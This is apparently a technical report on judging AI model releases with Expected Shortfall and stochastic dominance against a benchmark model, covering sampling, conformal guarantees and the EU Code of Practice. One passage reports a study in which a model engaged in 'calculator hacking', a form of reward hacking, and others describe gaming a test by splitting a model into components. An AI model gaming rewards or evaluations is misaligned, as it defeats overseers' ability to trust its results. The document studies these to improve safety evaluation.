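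B's score also doesn't depend on how often its disasters happen, and would still be 900 if they happened once in a billion uses. Burzoni and colleagues interpret the score another way. For each risk-averse evaluator, there is a smallest m that makes X − m at least as good as Z, and adjusted ES is the largest of these amounts. An evaluator who only averages the losses would still accept B if each of its losses were 0.1 higher. One who counts only the part of each loss above 100 would require the full reduction of 900.

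This gives a lot of influence to very cautious evaluators. Imagine a model C that causes a loss of 101 once in a billion uses and is otherwise harmless. C fails against Z, which causes a loss of 100 in one use in a hundred, although hardly anyone would prefer Z. Burzoni and colleagues discuss a similar example from Leshno and Levy, in which one portfolio pays a million dollars with a probability of 99% and nothing otherwise, while another always pays one dollar. Most people prefer the first, but it doesn't dominate the second, because it pays less in its worst 1% of cases. (The paper says that it falls short only beyond a level of about 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, but direct calculation gives about 0.99.)

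They suggest removing the limit above the level where the better portfolio falls short. Removing it for the worst two billionths of uses would be enough to admit C. Removing it for the worst 2% would also admit B, because B's profile exceeds Z's only above p = 0.98. The cut-off therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on which model is being tested.

### Limits drawn by hand

An evaluator may prefer to draw the target profile directly, without a benchmark model, but not every curve is the ES profile of a possible loss. Burzoni and colleagues show that a curve g is an ES profile exactly when two sets of conditions hold. The function (1 − p)·g(p) must be concave, meaning that its slope never increases, and must shrink to 0 as p approaches 1. The curve g itself must be finite at every level below 1, left-continuous everywhere and right-continuous at 0.

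The product (1 − p)·ES_p(X) is the running total used earlier to compare A with Z, taken over the worst 1 − p share of uses. As Guan and colleagues note, its slope at p is −VaR_p(X), except possibly at isolated points. Quantiles never decrease as p increases, so the slope never increases. Conversely, the slope of a suitable hand-drawn curve gives the quantiles of a loss, and these determine its distribution.

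Several natural-looking curves fail the test:

- A limit of 24 up to p = 0.95 and 100 above it makes the product jump from 1.2 to 5 at 0.95. No loss behaves like this, because the total harm in the worst uses cannot jump up when the evaluator looks at slightly fewer of them.
- The smooth curve g(p) = 100p² gives 100(p² − p³), whose slope increases until p = 1/3.
- With g(p) = 1/(1 − p), the product is 1 at every level below 1. Every tail would have to contain a total loss of 1, however thin the tail was, so the last condition fails.

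The straight line g(p) = 100p passes, and it describes a loss spread evenly between −100 and 100. If a harm scale has no negative values, the product must also never rise as p rises. The straight line fails this condition. Its mean loss, the value at p = 0, is 0, and without negative losses a model can have a mean of 0 only if it never does any harm.

A curve that fails these conditions can still serve as a limit. If a loss meets the limit, so does every loss that dominates it. But there is then no worst acceptable loss distribution, so the evaluator cannot describe the limit as a comparison with a single benchmark.

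### What the 900 means

In finance, 900 is an amount of cash, and an investor who adds it to a position reduces every possible loss by 900. No safeguard does this to the harm from an AI model. Subtracting 900 from all of B's losses reduces the disasters to losses of 100, but it also gives each harmless use a loss of −900, as if that use did 900 units of good.

Treating the shortfall as cash to set aside would be misleading even if the harm were financial. The shortfall applies to each use, so B's developer would have to set aside 900 million units for a million uses, while the expected harm from those uses is 1.1 million units.

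A proportional reduction fits harm better, because it leaves harmless uses at zero. If all of a model's losses shrink by the same percentage, its ES shrinks by that percentage at every level. The reduction that makes X dominate Z is therefore

1 − inf_p {ES_p(Z) / ES_p(X)}

where inf, the infimum, picks out the smallest ratio, and a result of 0 or less means that X already passes. For B, the ratio is about 1.09 at p = 0, about 0.92 at 0.99, and 0.1 from 0.999 upwards. B thus passes once all its losses fall by 90%, which turns its losses of 10 and 1,000 into 1 and 100.

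Unlike the 900, the percentage doesn't change if the evaluator measures harm in different units. It can also be usable when adjusted ES isn't. Burzoni and colleagues show that if the benchmark loss has no upper bound, a loss that is always twice as large has an infinite adjusted ES. The required reduction in that case is 50%.

However, safeguards often make harmful incidents rarer without making them less severe. Suppose a filter blocks nine in ten of B's disasters. B's mean loss falls from 1.1 to 0.2, but it still causes a loss of 1,000 once in ten thousand uses. Its adjusted ES is still 900, and the required reduction is still 90%. To pass, B needs a filter that stops every disaster or a limit on how much damage one use can do, such as a maximum refund for an agent that issues refunds.

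The level where the profiles cross shows the filter's effect, which neither number captures. B's ES is higher than Z's only in the worst 2% of uses without the filter, and only in about the worst 0.11% with it. Reporting this level with the required reduction seems sensible, because a developer can then see progress on both frequency and severity.

### Choosing the benchmark

The benchmark sets the worst acceptable losses, so if Z gives useful help to fraudsters in 1% of its uses, the new model is allowed to do the same. A developer who gains users by making a model more permissive may also have an incentive to go right up to the limit. Similarly, Burzoni and colleagues prove that an investor who minimises cost under such a limit can do no better than a position with the benchmark's own ES profile. Their proof assumes a market where investors can buy any pattern of gains and losses, and AI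 developers have nothing like that.

The benchmark doesn't have to be an existing model. Burzoni and colleagues mention historical losses, losses under stress and a target distribution as possible choices. An evaluator who wants steady improvement could use half of Z's profile as the benchmark. A would then fail with an adjusted ES of 50, since its largest loss is 100 and the new limit is 50.

Another option is to add an absolute limit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing misuse thresholds on expected harm. It breaks cyber and biological risks into scenarios and separates the harm AI adds in each from the harm that would occur without it. The estimate uses test scores as a proxy for the model's capability and also depends on how the developer deploys the model. Such a threshold could rule out a model that dominates a very harmful predecessor. But it requires many more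 assumptions than comparing two sets of losses. It also cannot replace the check on the tail, because it uses an expected value.

A benchmark can also be too safe. A model that refuses every request might have no harm losses, and no model that ever did harm could pass against it. The dominance rule doesn't count benefits, so whoever chooses the benchmark decides how much harm is acceptable in exchange for a useful model. The best argument for choosing a model already in wide use is probably that people have had some chance to see what it does and object. This argument is not very strong, because they may not have known about the harm.

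A single benchmark for all harms also allows trade-offs between them. A new model could still dominate Z if it caused fewer losses from bad medical advice but more from cyberattacks. Burzoni and colleagues note that different categories of risk may call for different target profiles. A separate benchmark for each type of harm would prevent an improvement in one from offsetting a deterioration in another.

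### Successive releases

If every new model must dominate its predecessor, the limit cannot rise, because when X dominates Y and Y dominates Z, X also dominates Z. But evaluators who estimate losses from samples will usually have to allow some tolerance, and these tolerances compound. If each release's ES may exceed that of the one before by 5% at every level, the tenth release's ES may exceed the original model's by 63%.

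The developer can avoid this by comparing every release with the original benchmark, so that the tolerance applies only once. But users' queries change over the years, so the developer has to keep the old model running and test it on current queries. If those queries are more dangerous than before, perhaps because users have learned new ways around the safeguards, Z's measured losses rise, and so does the limit.

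Some evidence from finance suggests that updating a limit over time can hide rising risk. Alexander, Laudagé and Sass (2024), in *Risk Measures Based on Target Risk Profiles*, tested generalisations of adjusted ES on the S&P 500 share index. When the limit was a fixed target taken from a volatile period, the measures showed crises clearly. When the researchers recalculated the target over time, the measures could understate crises, and the researchers concluded that only less risk-averse investors should use that procedure. The likely reason for the understatement is that the limit and the losses rise together, which keeps the gap between them small. Share prices are very different from harm scores, but the same thing could happen with a benchmark that evaluators keep updating.

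When models are getting safer, using the newest model as the benchmark makes the limit stricter. Once A has replaced Z as the benchmark, Z itself would fail, because its ES at 0.99 is 45 higher than A's. This may be desirable, but it could also make a developer hesitate to release an unusually safe model, because every later model would have to match it.

### Volume of use

All these comparisons are per use, so a model that passes them can still cause more harm in total if it is used more. If Z handles a million uses and A handles ten million, the expected harm is 1.2 million units from Z and 9.5 million from A. A's expected total is lower than Z's only if A handles less than about 1.26 times as many uses as Z.

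Even a small service has enough volume for this to matter. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) illustrates with a calculation how a modest failure rate can lead to a considerable expected liability over a year. Its example platform has 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries a day, or about 3.65 million queries a year. At that volume, A would cause about 18,000 losses of 100 every year.

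The evaluator can account for volume in the dominance test by using the same number of cases for both models. If that number is ten million, the evaluator counts Z as harmless in the nine million cases it doesn't handle. Z then has a loss of 100 in 0.1% of cases and a loss of 10 in 0.2%. A fails against this benchmark with an adjusted ES of 76, which is the largest gap between the two models' ES. It occurs at p = 0.995, where A's ES is 100 and Z's is 24.

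That calculation assumes that the extra nine million uses would otherwise have caused no harm. If people would have taken those queries to other models like Z, the benchmark should include Z's losses for all ten million cases, and A passes again. The volume objection therefore depends on what people would otherwise have done, because growth increases total harm if it adds new uses but may reduce it if it replaces more harmful ones.

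Some risk models avoid the problem by estimating total harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the expected worldwide harm per year from a given type of attack. This takes volume into account but gives less information about the tail. The method uses estimates of the uncertainty around the mean, because people find it hard to judge the likelihood and size of extreme events intuitively. The paper acknowledges that rare catastrophes may contribute much of the expected harm, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. An annual limit on total harm could therefore supplement a per-use dominance test, but would be a poor substitute for it.

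### Combining models that pass

Suppose an AI agent calls two models for each task, and the harm from the task is the sum of their losses. Both models have A's loss distribution, so each passes against Z. The agent does not pass, because its largest loss is 200, which gives it an adjusted ES of 100. This is true even if the two models' losses are independent, in which case only one task in 40,000 has a loss of 100 from each model.

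This happens because adjusted ES is convex but not always subadditive. Under a subadditive measure, the risk of a sum is never higher than the total of the separate risks. Here the separate risks are both 0, but the risk of the sum is 100. Convexity guarantees only that the average of two acceptable losses is acceptable, and the agent's users suffer the sum of the losses, which is twice the average.

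Because ordinary ES is subadditive, the ES of the sum is at most the sum of the two models' ES at every level. So if each model's profile stays within half of Z's, the agent is certain to pass against Z, however the failures coincide. Two copies of A would not qualify, since A's profile exceeds half of Z's. A developer can also divide the limit unequally, giving a larger share to the component that does the riskier work.

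The comparison is simpler if the system sends each query to just one of the two models. For every risk-averse evaluator, the system's average badness is then a weighted average of the two models' average badness. If each model dominates Z on the queries it receives, the whole system does too.

A developer could also exploit the lack of subadditivity. Suppose B's developer divides B into ten components, each responsible for a tenth of every loss. Each component's largest loss is 100, so each passes against Z, although nothing about B has changed. Finance researchers call this regulatory arbitrage. Burzoni and colleagues prove that the gain from splitting is limited for any loss with a finite adjusted ES, provided that the target starts at g(0) = 0. Z's profile starts at its mean of 1.2, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and more components always make the test easier. Evaluators can prevent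 this by testing the complete system on whole tasks.

### Whether anyone uses such a rule

No developer, standards body or regulator appears to make a model's release depend on stochastic dominance over a benchmark. Companies don't publish all their internal criteria, so one may have an unpublished rule like this.

Nitsure and colleagues propose using dominance to select and rank language models. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* uses it in training, with a constraint that compares the new model's losses with a reference model's at each quantile. The constraint adds up the gaps where the new model's loss is lower, ignores those where it is higher, and requires the total to reach a set minimum. Against Z, A's total is 0.005 × 90 = 0.45, while B's is 0.009 × 90 + 0.019 × 10 = 1. With a minimum of 0.5, B would pass and A would fail. In the paper's experiments the method made answers less harmful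 than Safe RLHF did, so ignoring the quantiles where the new model is worse may matter little in training, but it would be a serious weakness in a release rule.

Developers' published safety policies mostly focus on what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, which evaluates frontier models, lists twelve companies with such policies. In the original version, from August 2024, METR noted that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, such as the potential to help develop biological weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), xAI ties deployment to thresholds on test scores but argues that a release's expected benefits may outweigh the risks a test identifies. A strict dominance rule would not allow a release on those grounds.

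The closest existing rule is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code that helps providers of general-purpose AI models comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) describes how its practices align with the Code. The Code lets a provider classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk, on three conditions. The provider must not foresee any materially different risk scenario. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on any relevant test, beyond a negligible margin of error. And the provider must have no reasonable grounds, including known differences between the models, to believe that the risk has materially increased.

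The condition on scores resembles dominance, because one higher score is enough to fail it. But the tests measure capabilities rather than harm, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A more capable model with much better safeguards could fail this condition even if it caused less harm at every tail level. B could meet the condition if it were no more capable than Z, and then only the other two conditions could exclude it because of its disasters.

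Passing exempts the provider from some requirements, such as independent external evaluation, but the decision to release the model depends on separate acceptance criteria. These are normally risk tiers that providers define by capabilities, and providers can optionally add estimates of risk. Providers must estimate the probability and severity of harm, and the European Commission accepts a probability distribution as one format. A provider could therefore add a comparison of ES profiles to its criteria without any change to the Code.

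The Code's conditions for the reference model address some of the objections to a benchmark. The provider must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. The model must also have undergone a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication, so an older model can qualify without the assessment. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it had skipped.

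The speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* calls this clause broad and gives the example of a developer that trains three models of different sizes at once and shows that the largest is safe. Comparing capabilities works well for a smaller model, because it is probably less capable and the developer gives it similar safeguards. The comparison works less well when a new model replaces an old one, since developers usually want the new model to be more capable.

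## Expected Shortfall at chosen levels on sampled queries

Comparing whole ES profiles requires estimating ES at every tail level, including levels where a sample contains only one or two relevant losses. Estimating ES at one or a few levels on sampled user queries is easier.

### Estimating the tail average

The evaluator draws n queries, scores the model's answer to each one and sorts the losses from largest to smallest. The estimate of ES at level p is the average of the n(1 − p) largest losses. If that number isn't whole, the last loss counts only in part. With 901 losses and p = 0.95, the tail holds 45.05 losses, so the evaluator adds the 45 largest to a twentieth of the next one and divides by 45.05. Statisticians call this the plug-in estimate because it replaces the true quantiles in the definition of ES with the sample's.

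The estimate also needs a margin of error. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, give a simple formula. One raises every loss below the sample's p-quantile to that quantile, takes the standard deviation of the resulting numbers, and calculates

standard error = standard deviation / ((1 − p) · √n)

Suppose 1,000 uses of Z contain each loss in its true proportion. ES at 0.95 is then 24. The 0.95 quantile is 0, so no loss needs raising to it, and the standard deviation is about 10. The standard error is 10 / (0.05 × 31.6), or about 6.3, and the 95% interval runs from about 12 to 36. For A, the same calculation gives 19, with an interval from about 10 to 28. A thousand uses are therefore far too few to show that A is safer than Z at this level. With separate random samples, the evaluator would need about 9,500 uses of each model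 just to make the margin of error on the difference as small as the difference.

The formula assumes continuous losses and can mislead when the quantile jumps at the cut-off, as Z's does at 0.99. The true ES there is 100, because exactly 1% of uses cause a loss of 100. A sample of 1,000 uses gives the right answer if it contains at least ten such losses, but if it contains only seven, the estimate is (7 × 100 + 3 × 10) / 10 = 73. No sample can give more than 100, so every error is an underestimate, and the estimate averages about 89.

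This downward bias is general. ES is also the smallest value, over all numbers t, of

t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / (1 − p)

The plug-in estimate of ES uses the t that minimizes this expression for the sampled losses, which is rarely the t that minimizes it for the true distribution. On average, the estimate is therefore never too high and usually somewhat too low. This bias matters little with hundreds of losses in the tail but can matter with ten.

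The evaluator can also draw several answers per query and enter each one in the sorted list as a separate loss. For a fixed number of answers, new queries usually provide more information than repeated ones, because answers to the same query tend to be alike. Repetition is worthwhile when queries are scarce or when the evaluator wants to know each query's elicitation probability. Changing a result can take many repetitions. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B until there were about 1,000 answers per request. When calculating the margin of error, the evaluator has to treat all the answers to one query as a group, or the margin will be too small.

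### Where the queries come from

"Sampled user queries" can mean messages from production logs, prompts in a test set, or messages from simulated users. A model's ES can differ greatly across these sources.

Logs come closest to actual use, because common requests appear in a random sample about as often as users send them. Williams and colleagues used this approach to analyse about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models, and compared predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult prompts also cover, the method predicted the direction of change correctly in 92% of cases where a rate changed by at least half, compared with 54% for those tests. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that each rate would stay the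 same gave better predictions in 9 of the 20 categories.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking in which a model does what its training rewarded instead of what its developers intended. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 answers and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, for example in how tools behaved. Changes in what users asked mattered less. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

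Errors like this also affect ES. If calculator hacking caused a loss of 100 each time and were the only harm, the predicted ES at 0.99 would be 0.17 and the true ES would be 3.52. When a harm is rare enough to fill only part of the tail, its contribution to ES is proportional to its frequency, so a 21-fold error in the frequency makes the contribution wrong by the same factor.

Outsiders seldom have access to a developer's logs, but Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, gave weaker but still informative predictions. They also regard traditional stress tests as necessary for tail risks, which weighs against estimating ES at high levels from logs alone.

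Test sets are easier to obtain, but few of them suit this procedure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 79% reduce safety to a pass or a fail, and only 36 distinguish degrees of severity. With pass-or-fail scores, ES adds nothing to the failure rate r, because

ES_p = min{1, r / (1 − p)}

If a failure scores 1 and a pass scores 0, a model that fails on 2% of prompts has an ES of 0.4 at the 0.95 level and 1 at the 0.99 level. Both values can be calculated from the failure rate alone, so most existing test sets would need new scoring before ES was worth calculating on them.

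Simulated users can produce long conversations and situations that a test set lacks. The same paper simulates American teenagers who turn to chatbots about their mental health, including conversations in which the problem emerges only gradually. It takes the frequency of each problem from a national survey of young people, though how common a problem is among teenagers may differ from how often they mention it to a chatbot. For severity, experts converted the four levels of a clinical scale into 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.

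In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol as for Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5, although 12.5% of each model's answers fell below the required standard. The difference comes from assuming that ChatGPT has 59% of the users and Claude has 3%. The burden is therefore an estimate of total harm and does not compare the two models' safety per use.

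### Weighting a test set by real use

An evaluator who has only a test set can correct for its unrealistic mix of topics. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes multiplying the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The paper takes refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and prevalence from WildChat. For Claude 3 Haiku, the results are as follows (the paper's main text swaps the figures for sexual content and violence, but its appendix has them the right way round):

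| Type of request | Refusal rate | Requests per 100,000 queries | Not refused, per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 50 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 140 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 790 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5,930 | 1,150 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are similar, but the model lets through almost ten times as many requests for sexual content.

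The paper also states that this weighting preserves the ranking of models, which is true within a single type of request but not for the total. With equal weights on the four types, Claude 3 Opus refuses 85% of requests and Llama 3 8B refuses 83%. With the WildChat weights, Opus lets through about 2,000 requests per 100,000 queries and Llama about 1,370, because Opus is more willing to write sexual content, which is by far the most common type of request. This doesn't show that Opus is more harmful, because the calculation ignores severity and counts every answer that isn't a refusal.

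The same weights work for ES. Each prompt gets a weight equal to the prevalence of its type divided by the number of test prompts of that type. The evaluator then goes down the list of losses, sorted from largest to smallest, until the weights add up to 1 − p, and takes the weighted average of those losses.

Weighting prompts by their frequency in real use can change which ones determine the Expected Shortfall. Suppose a test set has 500 harmful prompts and 500 ordinary ones, while only 1% of real queries are harmful. Without weights, the worst 5% consists of 50 answers, probably almost all to harmful prompts. With weights, the 500 harmful prompts make up only 1% of use, so at least four fifths of the worst 5% must come from ordinary prompts, which is about 20 answers. A severe answer to an ordinary prompt then counts 99 times as much as one to a harmful prompt. The weighted estimate is more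 relevant to users but noisier, so an evaluator who plans to use weights should include many more ordinary prompts.

Weighting also assumes that the test prompts of each type resemble real ones. Test designers often write prompts to be difficult, and WildChat's users may not be typical either. The paper offers the method as an illustration of how much prevalence matters, and the figures are not precise estimates of risk.

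### Eleven models on 901 prompts

Abhishek and colleagues carried out the basic procedure on a fixed set of socially sensitive prompts, with one answer per prompt and ES at 0.95. To obtain intervals they used the bootstrap. They drew 901 prompts at random from their own set, allowing repeats, recalculated ES for every model on that draw, and did this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. Six of the eleven models show the range:

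| Model | Mean loss | ES at 0.95 | 95% interval for ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 1.31 to 2.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 3.15 to 3.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 3.30 to 4.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 | 4.07 to 4.94 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.99 | 5.28 to 6.88 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 6.89 to 10.17 |

The published results for the eleven models don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in their tails. Whenever one model's ES is at least twice another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times as high. The means also vary more than the tails, by a factor of about 14 compared with 5. Models with similar averages can have very different tails, as B shows, but no such pair appeared in this experiment.

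Each ES figure is based on about 45 prompts, so it is less certain than the mean. For Llama 3.1 405B, the interval extends about 20% either side of the ES estimate but only 7% either side of the mean. Even so, the paper could distinguish 44 of the 55 pairs of models by ES. For each pair, it calculated an interval for the difference in ES on the same prompts, which is more informative than checking whether the two models' separate intervals overlap.

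The uncertainty matters most when a model is close to a limit. If an evaluator set a limit of 4, five of the eleven models would pass by their estimates alone. Only two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, would pass if the whole interval had to be below the limit. The stricter rule seems right for a release decision, because otherwise a developer could benefit from testing on too few prompts.

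The researchers also tried levels of 0.90 and 0.975. Each change reversed the order of just one pair of models, so the choice of level hardly affected the ranking within this range. They did not try 0.99, where each estimate would use only about nine prompts. One unusual answer could then change the result a lot, and the bootstrap can't help much because it only reuses losses already in the sample.

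The intervals show how much the results might vary with another set of prompts of the same kind. The researchers deliberately chose sensitive topics, so the intervals don't apply to ordinary use either. The choice of prompt explained 25.8% of the variation in scores and the choice of model 13.9%, so a different mix of prompts could change the figures considerably.

### A limit with a statistical guarantee

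So far the evaluator measures a model and then accepts or rejects it. Chen and colleagues instead adjust the system until its ES is below a chosen limit, with a stated level of confidence. Their method is conformal, which means it sets a threshold using a sample of real cases and needs no assumptions about how the model works.

The method uses human ratings to define the loss and an automatic scorer to filter answers. For each prompt in a calibration sample, the model produces several candidate answers, and people rate all of them. The system keeps only the candidates that the automatic scorer rates below a threshold λ. The loss for that prompt is the worst human rating among the candidates it keeps, or zero if it keeps none and declines to answer. Raising λ can only add candidates, so the loss never falls.

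The evaluator then calculates the plug-in ES for each threshold λ and adds a margin of error to get an upper bound. The evaluator chooses the highest threshold for which the bound stays within the limit at that threshold and every lower one. In use, the system generates answers until one scores below the chosen threshold. If the limit is 0.25 and the confidence level is 95%, the chosen threshold keeps the true ES of the human ratings at or below 0.25 in at least about 95% of possible calibration samples.

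This guarantee holds even if the automatic scorer is poor, which is an advantage because automatic judges disagree so much. A poor scorer only makes the system less efficient, because it has to discard more answers to stay within the limit. But people have to rate every candidate for every calibration prompt, and the guarantee applies to their ratings, including any mistaken ones.

Chen and colleagues avoided that expense by using an existing toxicity classifier, Detoxify, in place of human raters. They used 10,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic text from a model, with 40 answers to each from Llama 2 7B. Deliberately biased versions of Detoxify served as the automatic scorer. On held-out prompts, the method kept ES within the limit at levels of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. This is good evidence that the statistics work, but it doesn't show how well the method handles inconsistent human ratings or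 tails smaller than the worst 10%.

Conformal methods commonly assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration and future cases could equally well have arrived in any order. The proof here makes the stronger assumption that all prompts are independent draws from the same distribution. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may fail when that distribution changes. The guarantee therefore does not cover people who deliberately search for harmful prompts.

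The main version of the guarantee also holds only approximately, with the approximation improving as the calibration sample grows. Two other versions hold for any sample size but are more cautious. The simpler one allows for an error of up to

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

in the estimated share of losses below any given value, where 1 − δ is the confidence level. The experiment used 6,000 prompts for calibration, which at 95% confidence makes ε about 0.0175. The evaluator then has to assume the highest possible score for the worst 1.75% of cases. At the 0.99 level, the upper bound on ES is therefore just the top of the scale, whatever the data look like. Getting any lower would take more than 18,000 prompts at 0.99 and about 1.8 million at 0.999. The other version gives tighter bounds in the extreme tail but is harder to compute.

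In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) impose a weaker limit than one on ES while a model undergoes further training. They limit the share of safety prompts on which the model gets worse than a reference model by more than a set amount, allowing 5% in their main experiments. This limits the VaR of the deterioration, so it restricts how often the model gets much worse but not how much worse it gets. If B replaced Z, B's disasters could easily fall within the 5%. In training, they replace the simple count with a stricter measure that gives larger deteriorations more weight. One advantage of the rule over ES is that it compares the models prompt by prompt, so it can detect a new model that has the same loss distribution as the old one but fails on different prompts.

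### One level, several levels or the whole profile

A test at a single level never contradicts dominance, apart from sampling error. But it also ranks pairs whose profiles cross, such as B and Z. B passes at 0.95 and fails at 0.99, so whoever chooses the level decides whether B is released.

A limit on ES at one level loosely limits ES at higher levels. If no loss is negative, the total loss in the worst 0.1% of uses can't exceed the total in the worst 1%, so the average loss can be at most ten times as large. An ES limit of 100 at the 0.99 level therefore keeps ES at or below 1,000 at the 0.999 level and 10,000 at the 0.9999 level.

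Adding a limit at a second level makes the requirement stricter. The two normal losses that Burzoni and colleagues compare have about the same ES at 0.99, so a limit at that level can't separate them. A second limit of 1.5 at 0.9975 would accept the less variable loss and reject the other. Comparing full profiles would leave the two unranked, because the more variable loss has a much lower mean and so neither dominates the other.

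Burzoni and colleagues also compared ordinary ES at 0.95 with a measure that takes account of ES at both 0.95 and 0.99, using about 21 years of daily returns from two American share indices. The two measures roughly agreed most of the time, but the two-level measure was visibly higher during the dot-com crash, the 2008 financial crisis and the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Harm from AI models may not follow the same pattern, but it is plausible that a second limit would rarely matter unless a model has an unusually severe tail.

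The chosen levels should include the mean as well as the tail. Suppose an evaluator uses Z's ES as the limit at two levels, 24 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. A model that causes a loss of 24 in every use would pass both, although its mean is 20 times Z's. A third limit, at Z's mean of 1.2, would exclude it.

A model can meet all three limits even though Z dominates it. Suppose model D causes a loss of 100 in 1.2% of uses and is otherwise harmless. Its mean loss is 1.2, and its ES is 24 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99, so it meets all three limits exactly. But at 0.988 its ES is 100, while Z's is 85. Z dominates D, so no risk-averse evaluator would prefer D. If a model has no negative losses and meets the three limits, its ES can exceed Z's by at most 15 at any level up to 0.99. Beyond 0.99, the only restriction is the loose one described above.

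When the harm scale has only a few grades, the evaluator can cover every level by comparing the models at the mean and at the levels where the candidate's quantile jumps from one grade to the next. Between two jumps, the candidate's running total rises in a straight line while the benchmark's can only bend downwards, so the candidate's excess is largest at one of the jumps. For A, the comparisons are ES at 0.995 (100 for both models), ES at 0.95 (19 against 24) and the mean (0.95 against 1.2). With a five-grade judge, five comparisons are always enough. But the levels depend on the candidate, so the evaluator can't fix them in advance, and the comparison at the highest level may rest on very few answers.

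Higher levels require far more data. To have 45 losses in the tail, as Abhishek and colleagues did at 0.95, an evaluator needs about 4,500 uses at 0.99 and 45,000 at 0.999. Burzoni and colleagues suggest that the number of levels may depend on the sample size and on how often tail losses occur. This is sensible as long as the evaluator fixes the levels before seeing the results and doesn't treat the lack of a limit at higher levels as a sign of safety.

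| Rule | Data needed | What the evaluator chooses | Pairs of models left unranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Enough losses beyond that level | The level, which can decide the result | Only ties |
| Several levels | Enough losses beyond the highest level | The levels and, without a benchmark, a limit for each | Pairs that change order between the chosen levels |
| Full profile | Enough losses at every level, including the most extreme | The benchmark | All pairs whose profiles cross |

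There is no natural choice of level. Banking rules use ES at 97.5%, the Swiss insurance rules use ES at 99%, and the EU's insurance rules use VaR at 99.5%. For AI models, an evaluator with a few thousand scored uses could reasonably set limits on the mean loss and on ES at 95% and 99%. These limits would reject B without requiring an estimate of each model's worst possible loss.

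## Testing dominance from samples

Showing dominance is harder than showing that a system meets ES limits at a few tail levels, because dominance must hold at every level and the highest levels have very few observations. In a sample of 10,000 uses, the worst 0.01% is a single use. The ES profiles of two samples may therefore cross when the true profiles don't, or fail to cross when they do. Statisticians test for dominance in two opposite ways, and the same data can pass one test and fail the other.

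### Presuming dominance or its absence

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the evaluator rejects only if the data would be very unlikely if the claim were true. In most tests in this field, the null hypothesis is that the new model dominates the benchmark. Davidson and Duclos (2006), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, point out that failing to reject this hypothesis doesn't establish dominance, because the sample may have been too small to reveal a violation. *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (2016) calls it "simply wrong" to treat such a result as a guarantee.

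A bad model can easily pass when the sample is small. B is bad because one use in a thousand causes a loss above 100, which never happens with Z. If such losses were equally common in both models, the chance that the first four all came from B would be 1 in 16, and the chance for the first five would be 1 in 32. At the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator therefore needs at least five of them from B and none from Z to fail B. A sample of 1,000 uses contains that many less than 1% of the time, so B would almost always pass. With 10,000 uses of each model, B would fail about 97% of the time, so a developer could improve a dangerous model's chance of passing by testing it less.

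Lando and Legramanti (2023), in *A new class of nonparametric tests for second-order stochastic dominance*, note that the classic tests need bounded outcomes and can be poor at detecting violations of dominance. The tests they propose also take dominance as the null hypothesis.

The opposite test starts from the hypothesis that the new model does not dominate the benchmark. Rejecting that hypothesis leaves dominance as the only possibility. This suits a release decision much better, because the developer has to supply the evidence and a small sample makes dominance harder to establish. Failing to reject the hypothesis doesn't show that the new model is worse, since it yields no definitive conclusion about the ranking (*Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data*, 2024). The benchmark stays in use until there is more evidence.

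A dominates Z in second order exactly when, for every cut-off x, the average amount by which A's losses exceed x (zero for losses below x) is no higher than Z's. In one version of the test, the evaluator makes a one-sided comparison of these averages at each cut-off. Because A passes only if every comparison is significant, the evaluator doesn't need to correct for the number of comparisons.

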